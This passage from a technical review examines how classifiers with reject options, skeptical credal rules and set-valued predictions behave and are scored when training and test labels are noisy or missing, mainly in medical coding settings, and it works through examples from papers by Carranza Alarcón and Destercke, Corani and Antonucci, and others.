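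A further problem arises when the error rate depends only on the true class, because the paper then calculates the chance that a label is wrong from the recorded label and the overall frequency of the class, without using the patient's features. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and the records show 40% of those with it as healthy and nobody without it as ill. One in eleven negative labels is then wrong. In a group where 60% are ill, the recorded share is 36%. Correcting one in eleven of the group's negative labels raises this to only 42%, because 38% of them are actually wrong. With enough records, flexible models trained on such corrections would all predict that these patients are healthy. The distortion pulls every group towards the overall frequency, so it leaves the boundary at one half in place when the two classes are equally common, as they roughly were in all five clinical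 data sets.

### Labels that are sets

When annotators disagree about a case, the training data can keep all the labels they proposed, and the choice among them can wait. In partial-label learning, each training case has a set of candidate labels, one of which is correct. Fuchs, Kalinke and Böhm (2024), in *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option*, predict the label of a new case from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Each neighbour with informative candidates gives half of its weight to its candidate set and half to the set of all labels, to allow for the chance that the neighbour is irrelevant. The method then takes one set from each neighbour, multiplies the weights of those sets, and assigns the product to the labels they share, repeating this for every combination of sets.

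Suppose the possible diagnoses are pneumonia, stroke and fracture, and a patient has three neighbours with the candidate sets {pneumonia}, {pneumonia, stroke} and {pneumonia, fracture}. Pneumonia alone receives a weight of 5/8, and the two pairs and the full set receive 1/8 each. The lower probability of pneumonia is 5/8. The upper probability of a label is the total weight of the sets that contain it, which is 2/8 for both stroke and fracture. The classifier predicts a label if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other label, so it predicts pneumonia.

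If the second neighbour's only candidate had been stroke, 3/8 of the weight would have fallen on combinations with no label in common. The method moves such weight to the full set. The lower probability of pneumonia would then have fallen to 2/8 and the upper probability of stroke would have risen to 5/8, so the classifier would have rejected the case. Because the method treats conflict between neighbours as ignorance, the user cannot tell whether the evidence was contradictory or scarce.

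Fuchs and colleagues prove that their classifier accepts a label exactly when that label is more probable than any other under every distribution in the credal set. This is maximality for a single label with the zero-one loss. When a label fails this test, their classifier rejects the whole case, whereas an ordinary skeptical classifier would return all the labels it could not rule out.

They compared the method with nine others on ten standard data sets with artificial candidate labels and on four with real ones. One kind of artificial noise added three random labels to 70% of the cases, and the others made confusion more likely between particular classes or for particular cases. Without rejection, the method was about as accurate as the others. With rejection, it gave the best trade-off between the number of accepted predictions and their accuracy. The other methods had no built-in reject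 option, so most of them accepted a prediction when their confidence reached 90%, whatever the cost of rejection. Chow's rule would change that threshold with the cost, and the other methods might have come closer if they had used it.

A set of candidate labels doesn't record how many annotators chose each one, so a label chosen by nine of ten annotators counts the same as a label chosen by one. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, keep more of the evidence by using a credal set (a set of probability distributions) as the label. If 70% of annotators choose pneumonia, the set contains every distribution that gives pneumonia a probability of at least 0.7.

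The network has a shared body and two output layers, or heads. During training, the pessimistic head minimises the largest loss that any distribution in the set could cause, and the optimistic head minimises the smallest. Suppose a head gives pneumonia, stroke and fracture probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimistic target adds the free probability of 0.3 to the least probable class, which gives (0.7, 0, 0.3). The optimistic target adds it to the most probable class, which gives (1, 0, 0). For a new case, the network predicts the class with the highest average probability across the two heads and uses the distance between their outputs as its uncertainty score.

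So the classifier always has an answer, and doubt about the labels affects only how early it would reject a case. To get a skeptical prediction, a user could keep every class that no other class beats in both heads.

Wang and Chau trained it on photographs with about 50 human annotations each, on the predictions of another network, and on ordinary labels after moving a fixed share of the probability to the other classes. The table compares it with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last column shows the accuracy on accepted cases, averaged over all rejection rates. CIFAR-100 is a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

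| Training labels | Classifier | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy over all rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, CIFAR-10 | Two heads | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| | Ensemble | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Another network's predictions, CIFAR-100 | Two heads | 77.2% | 10.6% | 90.6% |
| | Ensemble | 72.7% | 29.9% | 86.5% |
| Fixed share of 5% moved, CIFAR-100 | Two heads | 79.3% | 2.7% | 93.4% |
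| | Ensemble | 80.3% | 9.1% | 93.8% |

The two-headed classifier takes less computation than the ensemble and is better calibrated in all three comparisons. Its advantage for rejection is clear only when it learns from another network. When it learns from human annotations, the setting closest to real doubt about labels, the gain is 0.2 percentage points, and another method in the comparison reached 97.2%.

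Wang and Chau also prove a bound on the extra loss of the averaged prediction, compared with the best ordinary classifier the same network could represent. Most of its terms can shrink with more data and better training, but one does not. That term is proportional to the average width of the credal labels, which in their construction is one minus the share of the most popular class. Unexplained gaps limit the conservative rule in the same way. The bound is loose in practice. If the network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, can range from −5 to 5 and the average width is 0.3, this term alone is 3.0, while guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

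The proof assumes that every credal label contains the true distribution, and Wang and Chau distinguish their setting from label noise for this reason. They concede that the assumption may fail when there are few annotations or the teacher network is imperfect. It fails when a single annotator enters a wrong code, because with no recorded disagreement the credal set contains only the wrong distribution. It can also fail when many annotators share a habit. If every coder enters osteoporosis whenever a doctor has ordered the test for it, the labels will be unanimous and the credal sets will have no width.

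## How should a partial prediction be scored?

A classifier that leaves more labels open usually makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work for the doctor, so a useful score has to count both. Researchers have proposed several scores, which differ mainly in how heavily they penalize an unanswered question compared with a wrong answer.

### Incorrectness and completeness

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke score partial vectors with two numbers. If a case has m labels and Q is the set of labels that the classifier commits to, the incorrectness and completeness are

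IC = (number of wrong labels in Q) / |Q|

CP = |Q| / m.

Suppose the truth is (1,0,1,0,0) and the prediction is (1,\*,0,\*,0). The classifier predicts only the first, third and fifth labels and gets the third wrong, so IC = 1/3 and CP = 3/5. When it predicts every label, CP is 1 and IC is the Hamming loss divided by m.

If the classifier leaves every label open, IC becomes zero divided by zero, which Carranza Alarcón and Destercke set to 0 by convention. This is reasonable for one patient, since an empty prediction contains no errors, but it distorts averages. Suppose a classifier commits to every label for every patient and gets 20% of them wrong. If it then leaves every label open for a random half of the patients, its average IC falls to 10%, although its remaining predictions are as unreliable as before. A classifier that never commits to a label has a perfect IC of 0. A fall in IC therefore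 means little unless we also know the completeness, which fell from 1 to 0.5 in this example.

Pooling the labels removes part of the problem. Pooled incorrectness, the total number of wrong labels divided by the total number of committed labels across all patients, stays at 20% in the example. Pooling also weights patients more sensibly, because an average over patients counts one wrong label for a patient with a single committed label as much as five wrong labels for a patient with five.

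Neither version distinguishes a missed disease from a false alarm. One of Carranza Alarcón and Destercke's data sets consists of medical texts with 45 possible labels, of which the average text has 1.25. A classifier that predicted 0 for every label would have a completeness of 1 and an incorrectness of under 3%, but it would be useless. IC and CP suit a user who cares equally about every label and both kinds of error.

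The two measures also apply only to partial vectors, so the set {(0,1),(1,0)}, for the patient with exactly one type of diabetes, has to be scored as (\*,\*), which has a completeness of 0.

### Comparing policies at equal completeness

Each policy has its own parameter for caution. The reject option has a threshold, partial abstention has a cost c, and the skeptical rule has s, the number of imaginary records. No formula converts one into another, so comparing a skeptical classifier at s = 2 with a reject option at a given threshold may only show that one of them made fewer definite predictions.

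A fair comparison runs each policy at many values of its parameter, records the completeness and incorrectness each time, and compares incorrectness where completeness is equal. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same approach for classifiers whose rejection rate the user cannot set directly. Suppose three runs gave these results:

| Policy | CP | Pooled IC |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option, narrow band | 0.90 | 14% |
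| Reject option, wide band | 0.70 | 8% |
| Skeptical rule | 0.80 | 10% |

The skeptical rule looks better than the first reject option and worse than the second. To compare the skeptical rule with the reject option at a completeness of 0.80, we can let the reject option use the narrow band for a random half of the patients and the wide band for the rest. It gets 12.6% of all labels wrong in the first half and 5.6% in the second, or 9.1% overall. Dividing by 0.80 gives a pooled incorrectness of 11.4%, so the skeptical rule is better at that completeness. Averaging the two incorrectness figures directly would give 11%, which is slightly too low because the reject option predicts more labels with the narrow band.

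We must repeat the comparison at every level of noise or missing labels. If we keep both parameters fixed while training labels go missing, the skeptical rule's incorrectness may fall relative to the reject option's only because its predictions become less complete. The main charts for Carranza Alarcón and Destercke's downsampling experiments show only incorrectness, and the completeness figures are in an appendix.

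Equal completeness is also a demanding test for the skeptical rule, because it ignores how well the rule chooses how often to abstain. A user who knows the penalty c for leaving one label open can account for this by computing the average penalty per label, IC × CP + c(1 − CP), using pooled incorrectness. With c = 0.2, the penalties for the three runs are 0.146, 0.116 and 0.120, so the wide reject option has the lowest. With c = 0.4, they are 0.166, 0.176 and 0.160, and the skeptical rule has the lowest. But these are only three settings, and another value of s might do better at either penalty.

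### The error curve and its area

Researchers who study reject options draw the same curve for tasks with one answer per case, plotting selective risk (the error rate among accepted cases) against the acceptance rate. For these tasks, selective risk is the same as pooled incorrectness, and the acceptance rate is the same as completeness.

Researchers often rank classifiers by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues for this summary because the curve shows how many cases someone else will have to handle. The curve also works for tasks such as outlining an organ in a scan, where an answer can be partly right. The paper proves that for two classifiers of equal accuracy, one is better everywhere on this curve exactly when it is better everywhere on the ROC curve, the standard plot of how well a score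 separates two groups. The choice of plot therefore matters only when the accuracies differ or the curves cross.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. According to *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), AURC is an average of the losses in which each case has the weight −ln(a), where a is the share of cases that the classifier is at least as confident about. A mistake at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, while one just inside the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6, and the weight has no upper limit.

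AURC can favor the classifier that ranks its answers worse. Suppose two classifiers each get two of ten patients wrong. If we order each classifier's answers from most to least confident, the first classifier's mistakes are in positions 1 and 10, and the second's are in positions 4 and 5. Of the 16 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the first classifier is more confident in the wrong one in 8 pairs and the second in 10, so the first ranks its answers slightly better. But its AURC is 0.30, compared with 0.19 for the second, and a lower AURC is better. Traub and colleagues require a score to improve whenever the ranking improves and the accuracy stays the same, and AURC does not meet this requirement.

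Their alternative, AUGRC, replaces the selective risk with the share of all cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. A mistake then has weight 1 − a, which never exceeds 1. The two classifiers in the example have AUGRC values of 0.11 and 0.13, in agreement with the pair counts. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of six data sets.

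I think AURC still suits some users, such as a hospital that wants automatic answers for only its three safest patients in ten. That hospital should prefer the second classifier, which gets all three right. AUGRC suits users who count undetected errors among all patients. Both areas treat every acceptance rate as equally likely, but a hospital that has already chosen a rate needs only that point on the curve.

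Hendrickx and colleagues describe another single score, the combined quality, which is the share of cases that the classifier either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. Rejecting a case raises this score on average only if the prediction is more likely wrong than right. That never happens with a yes-or-no label and accurate probabilities, so a classifier that never rejects scores best. The score suits a user who considers rejecting a correct prediction as bad as accepting a wrong one.

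### Two doctors and the price of an honest set

When a task has many classes, a classifier may return a set of them, which ordinary accuracy cannot score. Discounted accuracy gives a set of m classes a score of 1/m if it contains the true class and 0 if it doesn't. According to Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá gave a theoretical argument for this score in 2011 by showing that it is the only one with certain basic properties in a betting framework.

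The same work also illustrates a weakness of discounted accuracy with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or ill. Doctor Random tosses a coin for each patient, and Doctor Vacuous always answers "healthy or ill". If the hospital earns money in proportion to discounted accuracy, it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability for each of Doctor Random's patients and 0.5 for every one of Doctor Vacuous's. The average earnings are the same, but a manager who dislikes risk should prefer Doctor Vacuous because the earnings never vary.

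The remedy is to apply a utility function to the discounted accuracy x. Zaffalon and colleagues proposed two:

u65(x) = −0.6x² + 1.6x

u80(x) = −1.2x² + 2.2x.

Both u65 and u80 give 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct single answer. A correct set of two classes has x = 0.5, for which u65 gives 0.65 and u80 gives 0.80. (A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper swaps the two formulas.) The F-measure, which del Coz and Bahamonde had already used in 2009, equals 2/(m + 1) for a correct set of m classes and always lies between the two utilities.

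| Classes in a correct set | Discounted accuracy | u65 | F-measure | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Lower variance is a weaker reason than it seems for paying Doctor Vacuous more than Doctor Random. Over 10,000 visits, their average incomes would almost certainly be within a percentage point or so of each other, so a manager who cares only about the yearly total has little reason to pay Doctor Vacuous more. A better reason is that a hospital given the diagnosis "healthy or ill" knows to order a test, while one given a confident diagnosis based on a coin toss does not. The extra payment should then depend on how much the test costs and how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Corani and Antonucci say that in real applications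 the utility should come from a discussion with the decision maker, and they use u65 and u80 as two plausible degrees of caution.

The choice between u65 and u80 can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A always gives a single answer to a yes-or-no question and is right for 85 of 100 patients. Classifier B gives a single answer for 70 of them, 63 correctly, and returns both classes for the other 30. A scores 0.85 under both measures, while B scores 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.825 under u65, which is below A, and 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.87 under u80, which is above A.

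With two classes, returning both is the same as abstaining and always scores 0.65 under u65. A single answer scores higher on average only if its probability of being right is above 0.65. Maximizing u65 therefore gives Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of c = 0.35, and maximizing u80 gives the same rule with c = 0.20. If its probabilities are accurate, a reject option with the matching penalty is the best possible policy under these scores. A skeptical classifier can beat it only by finding cases where the estimated probabilities are wrong, which its supporters say it does.

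Corani and Antonucci built two credal classifiers and compared them on 40 real data sets, and the result depended on whether they scored with u65 or u80. Each classifier is an ensemble of simple Bayesian models that uses a set of prior weightings of the models instead of a single weighting. BMA-AODE\* returned several classes for about 6% of cases and COMP-AODE\* for about 1%. COMP-AODE\* was significantly better under u65, but the difference was not significant under u80, because u80 gives more credit to sets and BMA-AODE\* returns more of them.

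Each also beat its single-prior version under both utilities. For BMA-AODE\*, the average gain was about 1% under u65 and 2% under u80, small mainly because 94% of its predictions did not change. On the other 6%, the single-prior version was right only 52% of the time, while the sets averaged 2.3 classes and contained the true class 90% of the time. Corani and Antonucci did not run a reject option on the same data. They note that a fair comparison would have to give the credal classifier the cost of rejecting, and they leave that comparison for future research.

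### Finding the best set, and paying for near misses

Once a user has picked a score, a classifier with one probability distribution can choose the set that maximises the expected score. K classes have 2^K − 1 non-empty subsets, but Mortier and colleagues showed in 2021 that few need checking if the score depends only on the set's size and whether it contains the true class. The best set of each size then consists of the most probable classes. The classifier sorts the classes by probability, adds them one at a time, multiplies the total probability by the score for that size, and keeps the best result. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as K log K.

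Suppose four diagnoses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Under u65, the top diagnosis alone has an expected score of 0.60 and the top two have 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.55, so the classifier returns only the top one. Under u80, the top two have 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and the top three have 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so it returns the top two. Under plain discounted accuracy, a classifier with accurate probabilities never gains by returning a set, because the average probability of several classes cannot exceed the highest one.

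Unlike a skeptical classifier, this classifier returns two diagnoses under u80 because its user dislikes errors, so it would still return both after a million records.

All of these scores treat every wrong answer alike. In 2012, Corani and Antonucci called it an open problem to compare sets with single answers when some errors are worse than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a solution in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026). Their example is a drone that looks for leaf diseases on farms and calls an expert on the affected plant. If the drone identifies the plant correctly but names the wrong disease, the right expert still comes, so the answer deserves some credit.

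They start from a table of rewards r(i, j) for predicting class i when the truth is j. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns something from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The score of a set Y with m classes, when the truth is j, is

U(Y, j) = (1/m) × (α + (1 − α)/m) × Σ r(i, j), summed over the classes i in Y.

The parameter α sets how much credit a set-valued prediction earns. If near misses earn nothing, α = 1 gives discounted accuracy, α = 1.6 gives u65 and α = 2.2 gives u80. In that case α must stay below 3, because at 3 a correct pair would score as much as a correct single answer.

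The search is almost the same, except that the classifier sorts the classes by expected reward instead of probability. It still adds them in order until the expected score starts to fall. Computing the expected rewards takes K² steps. Tran and colleagues prove that, for α between 1 and a limit that depends on the rewards, the score never exceeds 1, the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets, and the expected score has a single peak, so the search can stop at the first fall. Raising α never removes a class from the prediction.

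If a near miss earns 0.25, α can be at most 2.2. Above that, a pair containing the right disease and another disease of the same plant would score more than the right disease alone. Sets can also earn credit without containing the truth. At α = 1.6, two wrong diseases of the right plant score 0.325, compared with 0.25 for one.

In one test, a network assigned a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.39 for horse, 0.16 for ship and 0.15 for cat. With no credit for near misses, the best set was horse and ship. With a reward of 0.25 for confusing one animal with another, cat rose to second place because most of the remaining probability was on other animals, and the set became horse and cat. A second network gave airplane a probability of 0.48 for the same picture, and the rewards could not correct the error. The method suits users who can fill in the table of rewards, which has 1,521 entries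 for 39 plant classes unless the classes fall into groups.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) scores the credal set rather than the answer derived from it. The score is the distance from the truth to the nearest point of the credal set, plus λ times a measure of the set's imprecision, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no label, the distance is −ln of the highest probability the set gives to the true answer, and the imprecision is the width of the set's probability interval times ln 2.

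For example, a patient may have a best estimate of 0.80 for the probability of diabetes and a plausible range from 0.45 to 0.95. If she has diabetes, the single estimate scores 0.22 and the interval scores 0.05 + 0.35λ. If she does not, they score 1.61 and 0.60 + 0.35λ. With λ = 1, the interval is worse in the first case and better in the second. With λ = 0, the interval from 0 to 1 scores a perfect 0 for every patient. Scoring abstentions by incorrectness alone has the same fault. The user has to choose λ, which, unlike the cost of a referral, has no obvious meaning in money or harm.

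### When the test labels are wrong too

Every score so far compares predictions with the truth, but a hospital that has noisy training labels usually has noisy test labels from the same source. Randomly reversing a share q of the test labels distorts incorrectness in the same way as it distorts estimated risk. If a policy gets a share e of its committed labels wrong, its measured incorrectness is

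e′ = (1 − 2q)e + q.

With 20% of the labels reversed, a policy with a true incorrectness of 5% measures 23%, and one with 15% measures 29%. The order is right, but a threefold difference now looks like a minor one. Completeness does not change, because it does not depend on the truth. If q is known, the correction is

e = (e′ − q)/(1 − 2q),

which turns 23% and 29% back into 5% and 15%. A measured incorrectness well below q is a sign that the assumed rate is too high or that the reversals are not random.

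The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 committed labels, the standard error for the first policy would be 0.7 percentage points on clean labels, but it is 2.2 points after the correction. Matching the precision of clean test labels would take about ten times as many noisy ones.

The convention for empty predictions makes matters worse, because label noise doesn't raise the measured incorrectness of a case with no answers. Suppose policy A always answers and has a true incorrectness of 10%. Policy B leaves half of its patients blank and gets 18% wrong on the others, so its average incorrectness is 9%. With 20% of the test labels reversed, the measured values are 26% for A and 15.4% for B. The gap has grown from one point to more than ten because B leaves patients blank. To correct this average, we have to subtract q only for the patients who received at least one answer,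 or use pooled incorrectness instead.

Label noise biases the utilities for sets in a similar way. In a yes-or-no task, noise lowers the measured accuracy of single answers (if they are right more than half the time), but a set of both classes still scores 0.65 under u65. With 30% of the test labels reversed, classifier A from the earlier example falls from 0.85 to 0.64 and classifier B falls from 0.825 to 0.657, so B appears better. We can correct this by lowering the score for a pair to match the corrected abstention cost c′. For c = 0.35 and q = 0.3, c′ is 0.44, so a pair should score 0.56. B then scores 0.63, and A is ahead again.

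When records omit diagnosis codes, the measured error rates of positive and negative predictions need separate corrections. As before, u is the fraction of true 1s recorded as 0, and v is the fraction of true 0s recorded as 1. If positive predictions have a true error rate of e, their measured error rate is (1 − u − v)e + u. For negative predictions, it is (1 − u − v)e + v. The Madrid diabetes code has u = 0.207 and v = 0.015, so a true error rate of 5% is measured as 24.6% for positive predictions and 5.4% for negative ones. A policy could therefore reduce its measured incorrectness just by leaving the label open for every patient it believes has diabetes.

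These corrections assume that, among patients with the same true label, errors in the test records are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. This assumption fails when the classifier has learned the habits of the people who made the records. Suppose again that coders enter osteoporosis whenever a doctor orders a bone scan, and that the order is one of the classifier's inputs. The classifier will predict osteoporosis for all of those patients, matching the test records every time, so the measured incorrectness is 0. If only 75% of them have the condition, as Kang and colleagues found for the osteoporosis codes they checked, the true incorrectness is 25%. An average error rate cannot recover that figure, but checking the charts of a random sample of 400 of these patients by hand would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

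## Which policy held up better when labels were missing or corrupted?

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke seem to have published the only experiment that compares a skeptical classifier with a reject option on progressively damaged multi-label training data. When training labels were missing, redrawn or scarce, the skeptical classifier made fewer errors than the reject option among the labels it committed to. When labels were reversed, the two policies performed almost equally well. But the skeptical classifier left many labels undecided, and the experiment does not show whether a reject option that answered equally often would have done as well.

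### The data and the damage

The experiment used six standard data sets, the first three for the tests with damaged labels and all six for a test with small training sets.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Labels | Average labels per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotions | 593 pieces of music | 72 | 6 | 1.90 |
| scene | 2,407 images | 294 | 6 | 1.07 |
| yeast | 2,417 genes | 103 | 14 | 4.23 |
| CAL500 | 502 songs | 68 | 174 | 26.04 |
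| medical | 978 texts | 1,449 | 45 | 1.25 |
| flags | 194 images | 19 | 7 | 3.39 |

For the damaged labels, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke trained a separate naive credal classifier for each label and divided continuous features into five or six ranges. They set s, the number of imaginary records, to 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. At s = 0 the interval shrinks to a single estimate and the classifier becomes ordinary naive Bayes, which served as the precise baseline. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotated through all ten, and repeated this with ten different splits (10×10 cross-validation). They scored each run by incorrectness and completeness.

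The experiments damaged the training labels in three ways. The first erased a random 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the labels, and the classifier learned from the rest. The second reversed 10 to 60% of them, in steps of 10 percentage points. The third redrew 40, 60 or 80% of them, with the chance that a redrawn label is positive, β, set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

All of this damage was random, so the labels were missing completely at random, the mildest case. No setting imitates a hospital that omits codes. The closest setting redraws 40% of the labels with β = 0.2, which turns a true 1 into a 0 with probability 0.32 and a true 0 into a 1 with probability 0.08. The corresponding error rates for the Madrid diabetes code are 0.207 and 0.015.

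### Missing labels

As more labels went missing, both incorrectness and completeness fell, most clearly on the emotions and scene datasets. This happened because the intervals depend on s divided by the number of labelled records. Erasing 80% of the labels widens the intervals as much as multiplying s by five would, so the classifier keeps only its safest predictions.

The best result came from the emotions dataset. With 80% of the labels missing and s = 0.5, the classifier still committed to about 80% of the labels, and Carranza Alarcón and Destercke report a gain of 5% in correct predictions. If naive Bayes gets 20% of all labels wrong and the gain is five percentage points, the error rate is 15% on the labels that the skeptical classifier commits to. Naive Bayes must then be wrong on 40% of the labels left open, little better than a coin flip, because 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

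However, part of the five-point gain may come from how empty predictions are scored. In the extreme case, where the open labels all belong to a random fifth of the songs, the scoring convention alone would lower average incorrectness from 20% to 16%. Pooled incorrectness would show how much of the gain is real, but the paper uses the average over cases.

The effect was weaker on yeast, where the classifier needed a large s to become more accurate. The naive credal classifier's formulas explain why. Its intervals widen with each added feature and narrow with each added record, and yeast has four times as many records as emotions but only 1.4 times as many features. On the log-odds scale, the same s widens the intervals on yeast about a third as much as on emotions and a quarter as much as on scene. Using the same grid of s values on all three data sets therefore does not make the classifier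 equally cautious on each.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke suggest that the naive credal classifier 2, which Corani and Zaffalon built for missing values, might do even better. It would need changes first, because it handles missing features but not missing classes. When each label has its own classifier, a missing label is a missing class.

### Reversed and redrawn labels

When training labels were reversed, the skeptical classifier's incorrectness rose more slowly than that of naive Bayes, but its completeness fell. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke consider this loss acceptable in return for protection against adversarial noise. They also say the classifier sometimes improved by abstaining on the instances where the noise was introduced. That explanation is doubtful, because the training labels were reversed at random. No test case was more corrupted than another, and nothing in the training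 records marks which labels were reversed. Random reversal is also not adversarial in the usual sense, since an adversary would choose the labels that do the most harm.

At q = 0.5 the recorded labels carry no information. At q = 0.6 the noise reverses the relation between true and recorded probabilities, so a true probability of 0.9 is recorded as 0.42, and a classifier that learns the recorded labels well predicts the wrong label. At these two noise levels, the highest tested, a classifier can therefore do well only by leaving labels undecided, and comparing policies there measures how often each one answers.

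With redrawn labels, the skeptical classifier was more accurate than naive Bayes at every noise level and for every β. Changing β shifted the level of performance but had little effect on the trends. According to the formula, the shift should be large. With q = 0.8 and β = 0.2, recorded probabilities lie between 0.16 and 0.36, so a classifier that learned them perfectly would answer 0 for every label and get about 30% of the emotions labels wrong. With β = 0.8, they lie between 0.64 and 0.84, so it would answer 1 for every label and get about 70% wrong.

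When β = 0.5, redrawing 40, 60 and 80% of the labels is equivalent to reversing 20, 30 and 40% of them, so the two experiments should agree.

### The reject option on the same data

For the comparison with a reject option, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke predicted 1 if the naive Bayes probability that a label is 1 was above ½ + γ, predicted 0 if it was at most ½ − γ, and left the label open otherwise, with γ = 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = ½ − γ, so the most cautious setting has c = 0.05. The main charts compare all five settings with the skeptical classifier at s = 1.5 for missing labels, 2.5 for reversed labels and 3.5 for redrawn ones.

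When labels were missing or redrawn, the reject option did not respond to the damage once 40% or more of the labels were affected. Even at γ = 0.45 it did not abstain on the hard labels, while the skeptical classifier's incorrectness fell much faster as the damage grew. When labels were reversed, the two methods had similar curves, though the skeptical classifier did somewhat better on the emotions dataset. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke call the comparison preliminary and note that the skeptical classifier's parameter s and the reject option's γ are not connected.

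The two can still be compared on one scale. The naive credal classifier predicts 1 when even the least favourable feature frequencies favour 1. For a given number of records, this is roughly the same as requiring the naive Bayes probability to exceed some threshold. The table gives approximate thresholds for a label that applies to 31% of the songs in the emotions dataset, if the songs are spread evenly over six ranges of each feature.

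| Policy | Predicts 0 below | Predicts 1 above |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option, γ = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Skeptical, s = 1.5, no labels missing | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Skeptical, s = 1.5, 40% missing | 0.004 | 0.97 |
| Skeptical, s = 1.5, 80% missing | 0.0000002 | 0.99996 |
| Skeptical, s = 2.5, no labels missing | 0.004 | 0.97 |
| Skeptical, s = 3.5, no labels missing | 0.0004 | 0.992 |

The most cautious reject option in the experiment, γ = 0.45, is less cautious than nearly all of these skeptical settings. It corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.95, and at γ = 0.5 the classifier never answers. Naive Bayes often gives probabilities such as 0.999, so much of the useful range of thresholds lies between 0.95 and 1. The experiment included no thresholds in that range.

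### Why naive Bayes answers too often

Naive Bayes is overconfident because it counts related features as independent evidence. Suppose half of all songs have a label, and a strong beat occurs in 40% of those that have it and 20% of those that do not. A song with a strong beat then has the label with probability 0.67. If six features all measure the beat, naive Bayes counts it six times and gives 0.98. If 20% of the labels are reversed, a strong beat occurs in 36% of songs recorded as having the label and 24% of the rest, so the correct probability that a song with a strong beat is recorded as having the label is 0.60. Naive Bayes gives 0.92, so a reject option with γ = 0.35 predicts the label.

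Under the noise formulas, when 40% or more of the labels are redrawn with β between 0.2 and 0.8, every recorded probability lies between 0.08 and 0.92. A reject option with γ = 0.45 and accurate recorded probabilities would therefore leave every label open. The reject option in the experiment did answer, and made errors, so its probabilities were more extreme than the recorded labels justified.

Missing labels need a different explanation, because they only make the estimate less stable. A training set in the emotions dataset has 534 songs, and with 80% of the labels missing, only about 107 have a recorded value for any one label. About 33 of these are positive, or five or six for each range of a feature. Even if none of the 72 features were related to the label, chance differences between the counts would push the naive Bayes probability outside the 0.05 to 0.95 band for roughly a fifth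 of songs when the labels are complete and roughly two thirds when 80% are missing.

The skeptical classifier at s = 1.5 would leave almost all of those songs undecided when 80% of the labels are missing. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, because the classifier becomes more cautious without needing the number of missing labels as an input. Within one data set, it also gives narrower intervals to a song whose features fall in ranges with many training songs than to one with unusual features, even if naive Bayes gives both the same probability. Corani and Zaffalon's credal classifier also separated cases in this way.

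Reversing labels does not reduce the number of records, so it does not give the skeptical classifier this signal. With half of the labels reversed and s = 2.5, the approximate thresholds for emotions are 0.02 and 0.98, close to the 0.004 and 0.97 before any damage. Both policies then compare overconfident probabilities with fixed thresholds, which explains why they performed almost equally.

Redrawing labels does not remove records either, yet the skeptical classifier did clearly better there. One likely reason is the choice of s, which was 3.5 in the redrawn comparison and 2.5 in the reversed one, so the skeptical classifier was more cautious in the experiment where it did better. Noise weakens the evidence from each feature and moves the naive Bayes probabilities away from 0 and 1, so a classifier whose limits are already wide leaves more cases undecided. Testing both kinds of noise with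 the same s, and with β = 0.5 to make them equivalent, would check this explanation.

### The correction the reject option did not get

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke added the label noise themselves, so they knew its rates, but they used the same rejection thresholds at every noise level. Correcting for labels reversed with probability q shrinks the rejection margin around 0.5 from γ to (1 − 2q)γ. With q = 0.2, a rejection band of 0.25–0.75 narrows to 0.35–0.65.

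For redrawn labels, the band runs from (1 − q)(½ − γ) + qβ to (1 − q)(½ + γ) + qβ, or from 0.23 to 0.53 when q = 0.4, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.25. A song with a true probability of 0.9 has a recorded probability of 0.62, which is above the band, so the corrected rule predicts the label. The uncorrected rule leaves it open.

Both corrections narrow the band, so the reject option answers more often. In the experiment it already answered too often, so it seemed to need a wider band. The correction assumes accurate estimates of the recorded probabilities, which naive Bayes did not provide. A fair trial of the reject option would recalibrate the probabilities on held-out records before applying the corrected thresholds, for example by checking how often the label occurs among songs to which naive Bayes gives about 0.95. The recalibration would have to be repeated at each level of missing labels, since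 naive Bayes becomes more overconfident with fewer records.

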